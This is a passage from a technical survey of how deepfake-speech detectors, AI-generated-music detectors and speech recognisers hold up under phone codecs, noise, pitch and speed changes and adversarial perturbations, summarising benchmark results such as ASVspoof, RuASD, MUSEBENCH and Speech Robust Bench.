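Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, sent real and synthetic speech through seven calling apps, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. A detector trained on the original files had an equal error rate of 5.4 per cent on untransmitted speech and 13.8 per cent on transmitted speech. The rate ranged from 6.8 to 20.4 per cent across the apps. Xue and colleagues argue that noise suppression and similar processing often erase the fine traces that speech generators leave. Calls may also make real voices look synthetic, because software generates sound to fill gaps and add high frequencies.

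### Why a codec's error has no fixed size

G.711, an old codec that many phone systems still use, treats each sample separately. Its μ-law version computes

F(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + 255·|x|) / ln(256)

and rounds the result to one of 256 values, which the decoder converts back. The curve is steepest near zero, so quiet samples get finer steps. A sample of 0.5 changes by up to about 0.011, and a sample of 0.005 by up to about 0.0002. An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.002 therefore covers the error on quiet samples but not on loud ones.

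For all but very quiet speech, the rounding error is about 38 dB below the voice, a relative ℓ2 size of 0.013. This is about half the size of the PGD attack on the speaker recogniser, so an ℓ2 ball with the attack's radius of 0.027 would include the rounding. It would not include the phone's band filter, which makes a change of relative size 0.32 if the removed frequencies carry a tenth of the voice's energy.

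G.711 uses eight bits per sample, while AMR, a codec for mobile phones, uses as few as 0.6. AMR describes each piece of speech by a filter that imitates the throat and mouth and a signal that drives this filter. To find a good driving signal, the encoder tries many candidates and keeps the one that minimises

‖w ∗ (x − x̂)‖²,

where x̂ is the decoded speech and w is a filter that gives less weight to errors near the voice's strong resonances, where listeners notice them least. The encoder may therefore choose a version with a larger plain ℓ2 error because it sounds better.

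Compressed speech that sounds good to people may still be hard for a machine to recognise. Okocha and Grant (2026), in *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, tested neural codecs, which use trained networks to encode and decode audio, on conversations in African-accented English. One setting of the codec WavTokenizer scored best on an automatic predictor of listeners' ratings, but it raised the word error rate of the speech recogniser Whisper from 17.3 to 68.5 per cent.

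Because codecs round numbers, the gradient through them is zero almost everywhere, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

A codec's effect on a voice also depends on the other sounds in the recording. Rooms and microphones are nearly linear, which means that they change a voice in the same way whether or not there is background noise, and that scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Tseng and Harwath (2025), in *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs*, found that neural codecs lack the first property, especially at low bit rates, and that some lack the second at extreme volumes. Testing a detector on noise and on a codec separately may therefore not predict how it handles a noisy call.

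### The ASVspoof conditions

ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in detecting synthetic speech, added phone transmission in 2021 and neural codecs in its fifth edition. These are the main treatments of the speech:

| Treatment | Samples per second | Bit rate (kbit/s) | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-law or μ-law, internet call | 8,000 | 64 | 2021 |
| GSM, internet call | 8,000 | 13 | 2021 |
| Mobile call over the public phone network | 8,000 | unknown, then 64 | 2021 |
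| G.722, internet call | 16,000 | 64 | 2021 |
| Opus, internet call | 16,000 | 16 | 2021 |
| Opus, AMR or Speex, narrowband | 8,000 | 4–25 | ASVspoof 5 |
| Opus, AMR or Speex, wideband | 16,000 | 6–34 | ASVspoof 5 |
| MP3 or M4A | 16,000 | 16–256 | ASVspoof 5 |
| Encodec, a neural codec | 16,000 | 1.5–24 | ASVspoof 5 |

Participants in the 2021 ASVspoof challenge could train only on clean speech from the 2019 edition, though they could run it through codecs themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *ASVspoof 2021* that the ten best entries did worse on narrowband calls than on wideband ones, and worst on calls over GSM and the public phone network. The entries did about as well on internet calls from France to Singapore as on calls within a local network, so distance mattered little.

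A separate task in 2021 used MP3, M4A and Ogg compression, as on social media. Every entry had an equal error rate above 15 per cent, mainly because of unfamiliar recordings of real speech rather than compression. The best entry had an error rate of 15.6 per cent overall, but only 0.3 per cent when both the real and the synthetic speech came from the familiar 2019 collection, with the same kinds of compression. Its error rate was 0.6 per cent when only the synthetic speech was from unfamiliar collections, and 17 or 23 per cent when the real speech came from either of two unfamiliar collections.

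Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe the data for the fifth edition, which came from almost 2,000 speakers using their own equipment. The main score is a cost,

1.90 × (share of real speech rejected) + (share of synthetic speech accepted),

at the threshold that makes it lowest. Rejecting 5 per cent of real speech and accepting 25 per cent of synthetic speech, for example, costs about 0.35.

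Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report the results for 53 teams. Encodec, alone or combined with MP3, was the hardest treatment, followed by the narrowband codecs and then the wideband ones. One likely reason is that some speech generators use Encodec's decoder to produce sound, so real speech that has passed through Encodec may carry the same traces as synthetic speech. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) finds that, in training, developers should label real speech that has passed through a codec as real if the codec is meant for compression, but as synthetic if it is meant for speech synthesis.

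Codecs affect recent detectors less. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports equal error rates between 2.9 and 3.5 per cent for six of the seven telephone treatments in ASVspoof 5, and 4.5 per cent for the hardest. The rates varied much more between speech generators, from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent. These figures exclude Encodec, which is not a telephone treatment.

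### Noise, echo and codecs together

Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay (2025) measured how deepfake detectors' performance declines as noise increases in *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*. They mixed ASVspoof 2021 speech with household, office, outdoor and traffic noise at nine signal-to-noise ratios from 35 to −5 dB. The detectors used three speech encoders, which are networks pretrained on large collections of recordings to learn general features of speech.

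When the encoders were frozen and only the final layer was trained, the detectors did well on clean speech but poorly at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 dB and below. They often labelled noisy real speech as synthetic, so a bank using them would wrongly flag genuine customers. Training the encoders as well lowered the equal error rate by about 10 to 15 percentage points between 10 and 0 dB. The training and test noise came from the same collection, so the gain might be smaller with unfamiliar noise. The benchmark adds no codec compression or reverberation to what the recordings already contain.

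The Russian benchmark RuASD covers combinations. Lysikova, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing*, collected real speech from public sources and synthetic speech from 37 generators. They tested nine public detectors without retraining them. Where a condition combines several changes, they applied reverberation first, then noise or music, then the codec. These are equal error rates in per cent for six of the detectors:

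| Condition | TCM-ADD | Arena-1B | Arena-500M | wav2vec 2.0 | AASIST3 | Res2TCNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 14.3 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 22.8 | 23.1 | 37.3 |
| MP3 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 17.1 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 32.2 |
| A-law | 27.0 | 33.1 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 46.8 | 33.1 |
| AMR | 37.2 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 21.2 | 37.3 | 27.1 |
| Noise | 29.2 | 44.6 | 36.0 | 29.2 | 45.8 | 33.0 |
| Noise, AMR | 47.6 | 26.4 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 44.1 | 28.6 |
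| Reverberation | 45.6 | 48.2 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 35.1 | 33.2 |
| Reverberation, noise | 51.1 | 48.6 | 40.8 | 36.5 | 50.3 | 32.4 |
| Reverberation, noise, AMR | 38.5 | 47.8 | 34.9 | 35.2 | 47.3 | 31.9 |

TCM-ADD was the best detector on unaltered recordings, but it did no better than guessing (50 per cent error) when reverberation and noise were combined. Res2TCNGuard, the worst on unaltered recordings, was the best under that combination, mainly because the others became much less accurate. It still got about a third of recordings wrong, which is too many for it to be useful to a bank.

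Applying a codec after adding noise sometimes lowered the error. Arena-1B's error was 44.6 per cent with noise alone and 26.4 per cent with noise followed by AMR. Each altered condition uses its own sample of 3,000 recordings, so small differences between rows could be chance, but this one is too large for that. Perhaps AMR removes some of the noise that causes the detector's errors, or perhaps Arena-1B's training data included similar codecs.

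Neither bandwidth nor bit rate explains which codecs caused the most errors. Arena-1B's error was 33.1 per cent with A-law and 14.1 per cent with narrowband Speex, which has the same sampling rate and a much lower bit rate.

A detector called SLS, built on the pretrained encoder XLS-R, had an error of 22.1 per cent on unaltered recordings but close to 48 per cent under every codec, even MP3. Such uniform failure looks suspicious and could come from a problem in how the altered files were prepared for this detector. The simulation also leaves out noise suppression and lost packets, so it doesn't show how the detectors would rank on real calls.

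### Training on coded speech

The simplest remedy is to run training recordings through codecs. *A Study On Data Augmentation In Voice Anti-Spoofing* (2021) simulates much of the phone's processing by applying a band filter, changing the volume randomly, using a codec at a random bit rate and dropping packets at random. It reports significantly lower error on compressed speech.

*Where Words Begin and End* (2026) measures the effect of such augmentation on a different task, finding the boundaries between words. Without augmentation, phone processing increased the average timing error by 65 per cent. Sending half the training clips through simulated phone lines reduced the error on those kinds of line by 4.6 milliseconds, without increasing it on clean speech. On recordings from real phone lines, the error fell by only 1.3 milliseconds.

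Adding AMR to the training codecs hardly improved the model's results on AMR speech, so the remaining error seems to come from information that the codec discards, which training cannot restore.

Training on speech from real transmissions also helps. When Xue and colleagues trained their detector on both the original and the transmitted files, its error on transmitted speech fell from 13.8 to 8.6 per cent. They then added a penalty for differences between the detector's internal descriptions of the two versions of each recording. The penalty compares averages over whole phonemes, which transmission changes less than individual frames. Adding it lowered the error from 8.6 to 6.8 per cent on transmitted speech and from 6.1 to 4.8 per cent on the original files.

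### Approximating a codec

Adversarial training needs gradients, which a conventional codec doesn't supply. A common workaround, the straight-through estimator, uses the real codec to compute the output but computes the gradient as if the codec left the audio unchanged. Another option is to train with a neural codec, since most of its operations are differentiable.

*Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) trains a speech generator together with a detector to make the generator's output easier to detect. Training with only the neural codec DAC generalized well to conventional codecs, with only minor loss of sound quality. Codec training made little difference at 64 and 128 kilobits a second, where detection already worked well without it. Training at 16 kilobits a second gave the most robust detection but the worst sound. This approach needs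 the generator's developer to cooperate, and a bank can't expect that from a fraudster.

### Pretrained encoders

In ASVspoof 5, entries allowed to use pretrained encoders and outside data did much better than those restricted to the challenge's training data. On speech coded with Encodec, the best restricted entry had a detection cost of 0.35 and the second best 0.55, while the three best unrestricted entries were all below 0.2. Outside data may account for part of the difference.

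Sen and colleagues' frozen encoders show that pretraining alone is not enough. A large encoder does not guarantee better results on calls either. In the Microsoft study *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) compared two detectors built on a pretrained encoder with 317 million weights against a small detector with 3.6 million. They tested the detectors on staged fraud calls in which 80 participants around the world spoke to call-centre agents, sometimes using a cloned voice.

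The researchers also made training data by sending synthetic speech through real phone calls, either directly or from a loudspeaker held to the phone. Adding these recordings to the training set generally improved results on the staged calls more than adding a much larger set of speech processed with neural codecs and similar networks. All versions already used simulated codecs, so real calls evidently change speech in ways that the simulation doesn't reproduce.

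With all the training data and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of real callers, the small detector caught 89.4 per cent of cloned voices fed directly into the call, and the better of the two large detectors caught 88.2 per cent. When the cloned voices were played from a loudspeaker, that large detector caught 76.3 per cent, clearly more than the small one.

### Adversarial training on real calls

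The frequency-selective training of Zhang and colleagues is of limited use on narrowband calls. It protects evidence between 4 and 8 kHz, but these calls have only 8,000 samples a second and so contain nothing above 4 kHz.

Such training could still help indirectly if it made the network rely more on lower frequencies, but low-pass filters remained among the most harmful changes in Zhang's tests. Wideband calls keep most of the band between 4 and 8 kHz, so the training could still protect evidence in that range. Useful evidence also exists below 4 kHz, since Delgado's detectors used only sound sampled 8,000 times a second.

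Alavi's detector did slightly worse on telephone and internet calls after norm-bounded training on adversarial noise, which is the most direct evidence on this kind of training. Neither Delgado's group nor Xue's tried it, so their results don't show whether it would help on live conversations, with noise suppression and a cloned voice playing from a loudspeaker.

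## Pitch and speed changes against detectors of AI-generated music

A change of pitch or speed leaves most of a music generator's traces in the recording but moves them to other frequencies, where some detectors fail to recognise them. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) describes a small network, built at the streaming service Deezer, that was 99.8 per cent accurate on unaltered recordings. But it recognised only 1 to 3 per cent of the synthetic recordings from some sources after pitch shifts of up to two semitones.

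### Detecting the decoder

Many music generators work in two stages. One network generates the piece as a sequence of compact codes, and a second, the decoder, turns the codes into sound. The decoder often comes from a neural codec such as Encodec or DAC. Afchar and colleagues tried to detect the decoder and ignore the composition.

The dataset contained 25,000 real tracks from the Free Music Archive (FMA), a public collection, and nine reconstructions of each. Three came from Encodec and three from DAC, at different bit rates. Two came from GriffinMel, which rebuilds sound from a mel spectrogram, and one from the decoder of the music generator Musika. Because each reconstruction had the same melody, genre and file format as the original, the network could not rely on irrelevant differences, such as one class containing more classical music.

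The network has six convolutional layers and 1.6 million weights, according to the paper's first version, *Detecting music deepfakes is easy but actually hard* (2024). It uses amplitude spectrograms to label 0.8-second excerpts. It also correctly labelled 99.9 per cent of 2,500 excerpts generated from text prompts by MusicGen, which has an Encodec decoder.

Afchar and colleagues then altered the test recordings without retraining the network. They stretched tracks to between 80 and 120 per cent of their tempo and ran the codecs at 64 kilobits a second. These are the percentages of recordings that the network labelled correctly, with ranges over the different settings of each decoder:

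| Change | Encodec | DAC | GriffinMel | Musika | Real music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7–100 | 99.3–99.7 | 99.8–100 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Pitch shift | 1.1–1.2 | 1.7–3.1 | 97.5–99.3 | 96.4 | 99.4 |
| Time-stretching | 72.5–76.4 | 79.1–84.4 | 72.2–83.4 | 76.5 | 99.4 |
| Equalisation | 95.1–97.4 | 91.7–93.9 | 96.6–98.0 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| Reverberation | 95.9–97.7 | 93.7–96.0 | 91.2–94.1 | 87.2 | 99.7 |
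| White noise | 23.0–34.9 | 50.3–58.0 | 11.9–19.5 | 16.9 | 99.9 |
| MP3 | 7.0–57.0 | 44.3–69.7 | 41.3–92.4 | 49.4 | 99.3 |
| AAC | 0.8–12.7 | 2.9–7.5 | 26.7–56.9 | 40.7 | 99.7 |
| Opus | 8.9–15.3 | 8.3–8.8 | 55.0–90.1 | 63.4 | 99.5 |

Scores near zero mean that the network labels almost all of the altered AI-generated recordings as real, whereas random labelling would be correct about half the time. Afchar and colleagues conclude that the network detects traces of particular decoders and labels a recording as real when those traces are absent. In another experiment, networks trained on one family of decoders nearly always labelled music from the other families as real.

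This default to answering "real" makes overall accuracy misleading. The paper reports 66.6 per cent accuracy on pitch-shifted recordings, with real and synthetic music weighted equally, but a program that always answered "real" would score 50 per cent.

Fine-tuning the network on the manipulations reliably restored high accuracy, though Afchar and colleagues give no figures. They warn that "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method", so a detector tested only on the manipulations it was trained on will seem more robust than it is. They expect developers to keep updating detectors, as antivirus companies do with their software.

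### Peaks at fixed frequencies

Afchar and colleagues could not explain why the network was robust to equalisation, reverberation and, to a lesser degree, time-stretching. A later Deezer paper, *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), gives a likely reason. It attributes the artifacts in generated music to the way decoders raise the sampling rate.

A decoder may start with 150 values a second and have to produce 48,000. It raises the rate in several steps with deconvolution layers. A layer with stride k inserts k − 1 zeros after each value and then smooths the result with a short learned filter. If s is the layer's input and v is the version with zeros, the spectrum of v is

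V(ω) = Σ v(m) · e^(−iωm) = Σ s(n) · e^(−iωkn) = S(kω).

Since S repeats every 2π, V contains k copies of the input's spectrum. That spectrum usually has a strong peak at zero frequency, partly because the network adds constants to its internal signals. Each copy includes this peak, so an input sampled at f_s produces peaks at 0, f_s, 2f_s and so on, up to half the new sampling rate.

The learned filter typically spans only three to seven values, so its response changes slowly with frequency and it rarely cancels such narrow peaks. The next layer then copies the peaks again. The version of Encodec for 48 kHz audio has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together multiply the rate by 320. Its peaks can appear at any of the 161 multiples of 150 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz.

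The strides alone determine where the peaks appear. The researchers trained DAC four times, on three music collections and with two random seeds on one of them. The peaks were in the same places each time and differed only slightly in height.

A simple detector can use this pattern. It averages a track's spectrum over time, which blurs the melody, and subtracts a smooth baseline to isolate the peaks. A logistic regression then classifies the track using a weighted sum of the values at each frequency. This detector labelled more than 99.6 per cent of the Encodec, DAC and Musika reconstructions correctly. It also recognised every test track from Suno v3.5 and Udio 130, two versions of commercial generators that it had trained on, but only 39.8 per cent of those from Udio 32, which was not in its training data.

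Equalisation, reverberation and time-stretching change the height of the peaks but not their frequency. White noise can mask faint peaks, and codecs can remove them. Raising the pitch by one semitone moves a peak from 9,000 to 9,535 Hz and widens the spacing between peaks from 150 to 159 Hz. A detector with a large weight at exactly 9,000 Hz therefore misses the peak.

Detection scores for GriffinMel and Musika stayed above 96 per cent under pitch shifts, perhaps because the traces they leave in the audio depend less on exact frequencies. Both build sound from spectrograms, and GriffinMel leaves audible phase errors.

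In *The AI Music Arms Race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) easily fooled a commercial detector by converting recordings to a sampling rate of 22.05 kHz without changing their speed. The conversion removes everything above about 11 kHz but leaves the remaining peaks where they were.

### A template that slides

The sliding template of Dugelay and colleagues can find the peaks wherever they have moved. The detector computes the average spectrum of a 30-second recording, then redraws it on a logarithmic frequency axis with 1,920 bins per octave. After subtracting a baseline, it has a list x of peak heights. With w for the template and k for its offset, it computes

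z_k = Σ w_f · x_(f+k), summed over f,

score = σ( max over k of z_k + b ),

where b is a learned constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a generated track has peaks at 8 and 11.2 kHz, and someone plays it at 0.84 times its original speed. The track lasts 19 per cent longer, its pitch falls by three semitones, and the peaks move to 6.72 and 9.41 kHz. On an ordinary frequency axis, the first peak has moved by 1,280 Hz and the second by 1,792 Hz, so no single shift of the template would match both. On the logarithmic axis, both have moved by the same distance:

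1,920 · log₂(0.84) ≈ −483 bins.

If the template has a weight of 1 at each original peak and 0 elsewhere, and both peaks have height 1, the best match for the original track is 2, at an offset of 0. For the slowed track it is also 2, at an offset of −483. (The paper's text has frequencies scaling by 1/α instead of α, which would reverse the direction of the shift but not its length.)

The offset also gives the speed factor, since 2^(−483/1,920) = 0.84. On tracks from Suno v5, the detector's estimates of this factor were off by 0.0004 on average, about one bin. An extra term in the training loss rewards the detector for finding the correct offset. Without this term, the template's weights near the edges of the frequency band shrank towards zero.

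### Design and augmentation combined

Dugelay and colleagues compared their detector with the earlier one, which expects the peaks at fixed frequencies. They trained each on unaltered tracks and, separately, on tracks with random speed factors between about 0.7 and 1.4. They also tested SpecTTTra, a transformer for detecting generated songs, as its developers had released it. These are the F1 scores on tracks with speed factors in the same range:

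| Detector | Training speeds | Suno v3.5 | Suno v5 | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed peaks | Original | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| Fixed peaks | 0.7–1.4 | 0.782 | 0.675 | 0.842 |
| Sliding template | Original | 0.754 | 0.732 | 0.574 |
| Sliding template | 0.7–1.4 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.855 |
| SpecTTTra | As released | 0.552 | 0.302 | 0.589 |

On Suno tracks, the sliding template and speed augmentation each helped a lot, and combining them worked much better than using either alone. On Udio tracks, the combination scored only slightly higher than augmentation alone. The comparison with SpecTTTra on Suno v5 is unfair, because SpecTTTra was not trained on that version and scored only 0.360 even on unaltered v5 tracks.

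Augmentation also lowered the fixed-peak detector's F1 on unaltered Suno v5 tracks from 0.998 to 0.885, presumably because few individual frequencies have a useful weight when peaks can appear anywhere. The sliding template's F1 fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

An F1 of 0.732 is low for a detector designed to be unaffected by speed changes. Combined with a precision of 0.993, it means that the detector trained at the original speed detected only about 58 per cent of the speed-changed Suno v5 tracks. It probably missed the rest because it uses only the band from 5 to 16 kHz, which spans about 3,200 bins. At a speed factor of 0.84, a 483-bin portion of the pattern shifts below the band, and at 0.7 nearly a third of the pattern does. The best match is then weaker and can fall below a threshold learned on complete patterns.

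The speed changes harmed the detector's ranking of the tracks much less than its classification at a fixed threshold. On the same speed-changed tracks, the same detector had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.986, which is the probability that a randomly chosen generated track scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Speed augmentation therefore probably helps partly by teaching the detector a more suitable threshold.

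The detector has a few thousand weights and trains in under five minutes, but it detects only music from generators whose patterns it has learned. Dugelay and colleagues did not test it on music altered by equalisation, dynamic range compression or codecs.

### The weaker result for pitch-shifting

The resampling step of a pitch shift moves all the peaks by the same distance on the logarithmic axis, so sliding the template can compensate for it. The time-stretching step also changes the peaks' strength, which sliding the template cannot correct.

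The template trained with speed changes had an AUC of 0.963 on pitch-shifted Suno v5 tracks but an F1 of only 0.279. Since its precision was 0.987, this F1 means that it caught only about 16 per cent of the generated tracks. Its F1 was 0.439 for Suno v3.5 and 0.707 for Udio. SpecTTTra had a higher F1 on the pitch-shifted Suno v5 tracks (0.347), although its AUC was only 0.700.

Dugelay and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold or retraining with pitch-shifted tracks. A lower threshold would catch more of these tracks, but a streaming service doesn't know which uploads are shifted, so it would have to apply the lower threshold to all music, including unaltered human recordings.

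### Eleven detectors under transformation and attack

Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, compared eleven detectors on music from ten generators. They trained nine detectors themselves and paid to use two commercial ones, Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI. For the pitch and speed test, they shifted each generated track by one or two semitones and set its speed to 0.9 or 1.1. For the adversarial test, they used ten steps of PGD with ε = 0.005. These are the percentages of generated tracks that each detector mistook for human music:

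| Detector | Input | Unaltered | MP3 | Equalisation | Pitch and speed | Gaussian noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed peaks (Deezer) | Spectral peaks | 2.8 | 12.3 | 6.4 | 93.6 | 19.6 | 26.4 |
| Q-SVM | Hand-designed features | 34.7 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| M5 | Waveform | 1.4 | 15.2 | 2.0 | 26.2 | 2.1 | 92.4 |
| RawNet2 | Waveform | 3.8 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 88.1 |
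| ConvNeXt | Spectrogram | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| ResNet18 | Spectrogram | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 11.3 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| AST | Spectrogram | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| ViT | Spectrogram | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 19.9 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| SpecTTTra | Spectrogram | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 10.7 |
| Ircam Amplify | Not public | 28.9 | 63.6 | 41.6 | 42.1 | 46.2 | 79.4 |
| Resemble AI | Not public | 35.3 | 27.7 | 42.0 | 29.8 | 32.1 | 39.3 |

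The fixed-peak detector missed 93.6 per cent of generated tracks after pitch and speed changes, as the theory predicts, but only 26.4 per cent under attack. RawNet2 missed only 5.3 per cent after pitch and speed changes but 88.1 per cent under attack. M5 was moderately sensitive to pitch and speed changes and even more vulnerable to the attack than RawNet2.

The attack was much stronger against these two waveform networks than against the other nine detectors, because Liu and colleagues computed the perturbations from those two networks' gradients. For the other nine, the adversarial column measures only how well those perturbations transfer. An attack designed for ConvNeXt, for instance, would probably do far more damage than the 11.7 per cent in the table.

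The transferred attack affected the five spectrogram networks about equally, with miss rates from 9.2 to 11.7 per cent. The networks differed more under pitch and speed changes. ConvNeXt, ViT and SpecTTTra did worse under these changes than under the attack, and ResNet18 did about as badly under both. AST did better under pitch and speed changes than under the attack, but MP3 compression harmed it more than either. Loudness normalisation, which the table leaves out, caused at most 2 per cent of misses in any of the five.

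Q-SVM missed about a third of the generated tracks however Liu and colleagues altered them. The attack raised Ircam Amplify's miss rate to 79.4 per cent, higher than under any ordinary transformation, even though the perturbations were generated using other networks. Resemble AI did slightly worse under equalisation than under the attack. Both commercial detectors were tested on smaller samples than the others, so small differences in their rows mean little.

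The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.025, five times the largest change the attack could make to any sample. Yet M5 missed only 2.1 per cent of the noisy tracks, compared with 92.4 per cent of the attacked ones.

Across the whole table, a detector's vulnerability to the attack is a poor predictor of its vulnerability to pitch and speed changes. But none of the nine trained detectors had undergone adversarial training, so the benchmark can't show whether such training would help. Robustness within a ball of radius ε = 0.005 would not guarantee robustness to pitch and speed changes, since even a semitone shift lies far outside the ball.

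### Relying on the music itself

Detectors can also depend less on the decoder's traces. Sofia, the detector in *Beyond Artifacts* (Han, Wen and colleagues, 2026), combines five pretrained networks that describe the singing, the audio effects and the large-scale musical structure. A small additional network sets the weight of each description for each song. Han and colleagues trained Sofia on music from older versions of Suno and Udio and tested it on music from eight newer generators.

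Sofia's F1 was 0.972 on unaltered songs, 0.871 after pitch shifts of up to two semitones, 0.959 after time-stretching and 0.894 with noise at an SNR of 20 dB. A version of Sofia with only the two networks for musical structure did better on pitch-shifted songs, at 0.923. SpecTTTra's F1 fell from 0.646 on unaltered songs to 0.491 on pitch-shifted ones.

The altered songs came from only part of the collection, so the difference between unaltered and altered scores does not measure robustness alone. CLAM, an older detector that looks for mismatches between vocals and instruments, scored 0.787 on the full unaltered set and 0.884 on the pitch-shifted songs. Pitch-shifting is unlikely to have made detection easier, so the altered set probably contained songs that were already easier for CLAM. CLAM also scored slightly higher than the full version of Sofia on the pitch-shifted songs.

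### False alarms on human music

Musicians and listeners also change the speed and pitch of human recordings. Sped-up songs are common on TikTok and make up the genre of nightcore. A useful detector must therefore classify a pitch-shifted human song as human. Liu's group altered only generated tracks, and in such a test a detector that labels every unfamiliar recording as generated would seem perfectly robust.

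RawNet2's low miss rate after pitch and speed changes is less impressive because the model also labelled 31.6 per cent of unaltered human tracks as generated. ResNet18 made almost no such mistakes on the benchmark's own human music. But when Liu and colleagues tested it on 8,672 FMA tracks uploaded before 2010, it labelled 71.6 per cent of them as generated. The rate was 20.2 per cent for AST and 5.6 per cent for the fixed-peak detector.

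Afchar's network labelled 99.4 per cent of pitch-shifted human tracks correctly because it defaults to "real". Other detectors are affected by the shift itself. *Evaluating Fake Music Detection Performance Under Audio Augmentations* (2025) reports that pitch-shifting could make any recording look either highly genuine or fake to the detector it tested, depending on the direction of the shift. Lowering Suno tracks by two semitones made them look real. Adding silence made recordings look more synthetic, and the detector classified an empty file as fake.

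The sliding template seems to cause few false alarms. The speed-changed test set of Dugelay and colleagues appears to include altered human tracks. If it contained equal numbers of human and generated tracks, the precision and F1 for Suno v5 imply that the sliding-template detector wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of human tracks, compared with about 18 per cent for the fixed-peak detector trained on the same speed changes.

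Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, used only edited human music as the negative class. They collected AI versions and edited versions of the same songs from YouTube. The edited versions included remixes and slowed or sped-up uploads. They trained PaSST, the transformer that Dettmer's group had attacked with filters, to tell the two apart. They kept all versions of a song in the same data split, so the network couldn't succeed by recognising a song from training.

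On ten-second clips, the network's F1 score was 0.836 for AI versions and 0.720 for edited ones. It labelled 28 per cent of the edited clips as AI-generated, even though it had trained on edited music. Moroşanu and colleagues classified a whole video as AI-generated if the network estimated a probability of AI generation of 0.6 or more for at least a third of its clips. This gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 81.1 per cent.

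The labels are uncertain because an uploader may have used AI tools for an edit without saying so. An "AI cover" may also combine a cloned voice with the original human accompaniment. The collection is small, with 15 songs in the test set, and it doesn't separate pitch and speed changes from remixing or compression. A controlled test would apply each change to the same human and generated tracks and report both false positives and false negatives.

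## Speech recognisers under changed speaking rate and pitch, and under attack

Among the music detectors that Liu and colleagues compared, vulnerability to an attack poorly predicted vulnerability to changes in pitch and speed. Speech recognisers show a similar pattern. OpenAI's Whisper is among the recognisers most robust to everyday changes in sound, but attacks can degrade it more than they degrade models that perform much worse in noise.

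A recogniser is a classifier that makes a series of choices. Given the sound and the text so far, it picks the next piece of text from a fixed list. The recognisers that Pizzi and colleagues trained chose from 31 characters, or from 1,000 or 5,000 word fragments. In models that work this way, such as Whisper, an early mistake can spoil all the text after it. Multilingual versions of Whisper first choose the language, and Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked only that choice. At an SNR of 45 dB, the attack raised the word error rate (WER) above 100 per cent on Armenian and Lithuanian.

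Other recognisers, including wav2vec 2.0, use connectionist temporal classification (CTC). They label every short frame with a character or a blank, then merge repeats. Playing "seven" at double speed leaves half as many frames for the same five letters.

### What Speech Robust Bench measures

Speech Robust Bench, a test suite by Shah and colleagues, covers 114 conditions. Most are digital changes to clean recordings from three collections: LibriSpeech (English audiobooks), TEDLIUM (TED talks) and a set of Spanish audiobooks. The rest include accented speech, synthetic voices, and meetings and dinner parties recorded by near and distant microphones.

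For ordinary changes, the main score is the rise in WER over clean speech, divided by an estimate of how much the change harms speech quality:

normalised rise = 100 · (WER_changed − WER_clean) / q,

where q is normally the average of the PESQ and DNSMOS quality scores. The division gives more weight to errors on recordings that should be easy. With environmental noise as loud as the voice, q is 88.5, so a rise of 10 points counts as about 11. With speech slowed to 0.875 of its original speed, q is about 51, and the same rise counts as about 20. By DNSMOS alone, which barely marks the slowed speech down, it would count as 57. The weight of speed changes in the average therefore depends heavily on the choice of quality score.

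Both attacks use PGD, at SNRs of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. One computes a separate signal for each utterance and limits its ℓ2 norm to between 1 and 32 per cent of the recording's norm, depending on the SNR. The other computes a single signal on a separate set of recordings, with an ℓ∞ limit, and adds it to every test utterance. For each attack, Shah and colleagues report the plain rise in WER, averaged over the four SNRs. These averages include the perturbations at 10 dB, which are usually easy to hear.

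### Two rankings

These are the results for nine English recognisers, ordered by robustness to ordinary changes. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Clean WER (%) | Ordinary changes (normalised rise) | One signal for all utterances (rise in points) | Signal for each utterance (rise in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
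| Whisper medium | 7.9 | 15.4 | 3.7 | 56.6 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0 | 15.9 | 8.4 | 71.2 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7 | 33.5 | 7.0 | 41.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4 | 33.5 | 13.9 | 36.8 |
| Whisper base | 9.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
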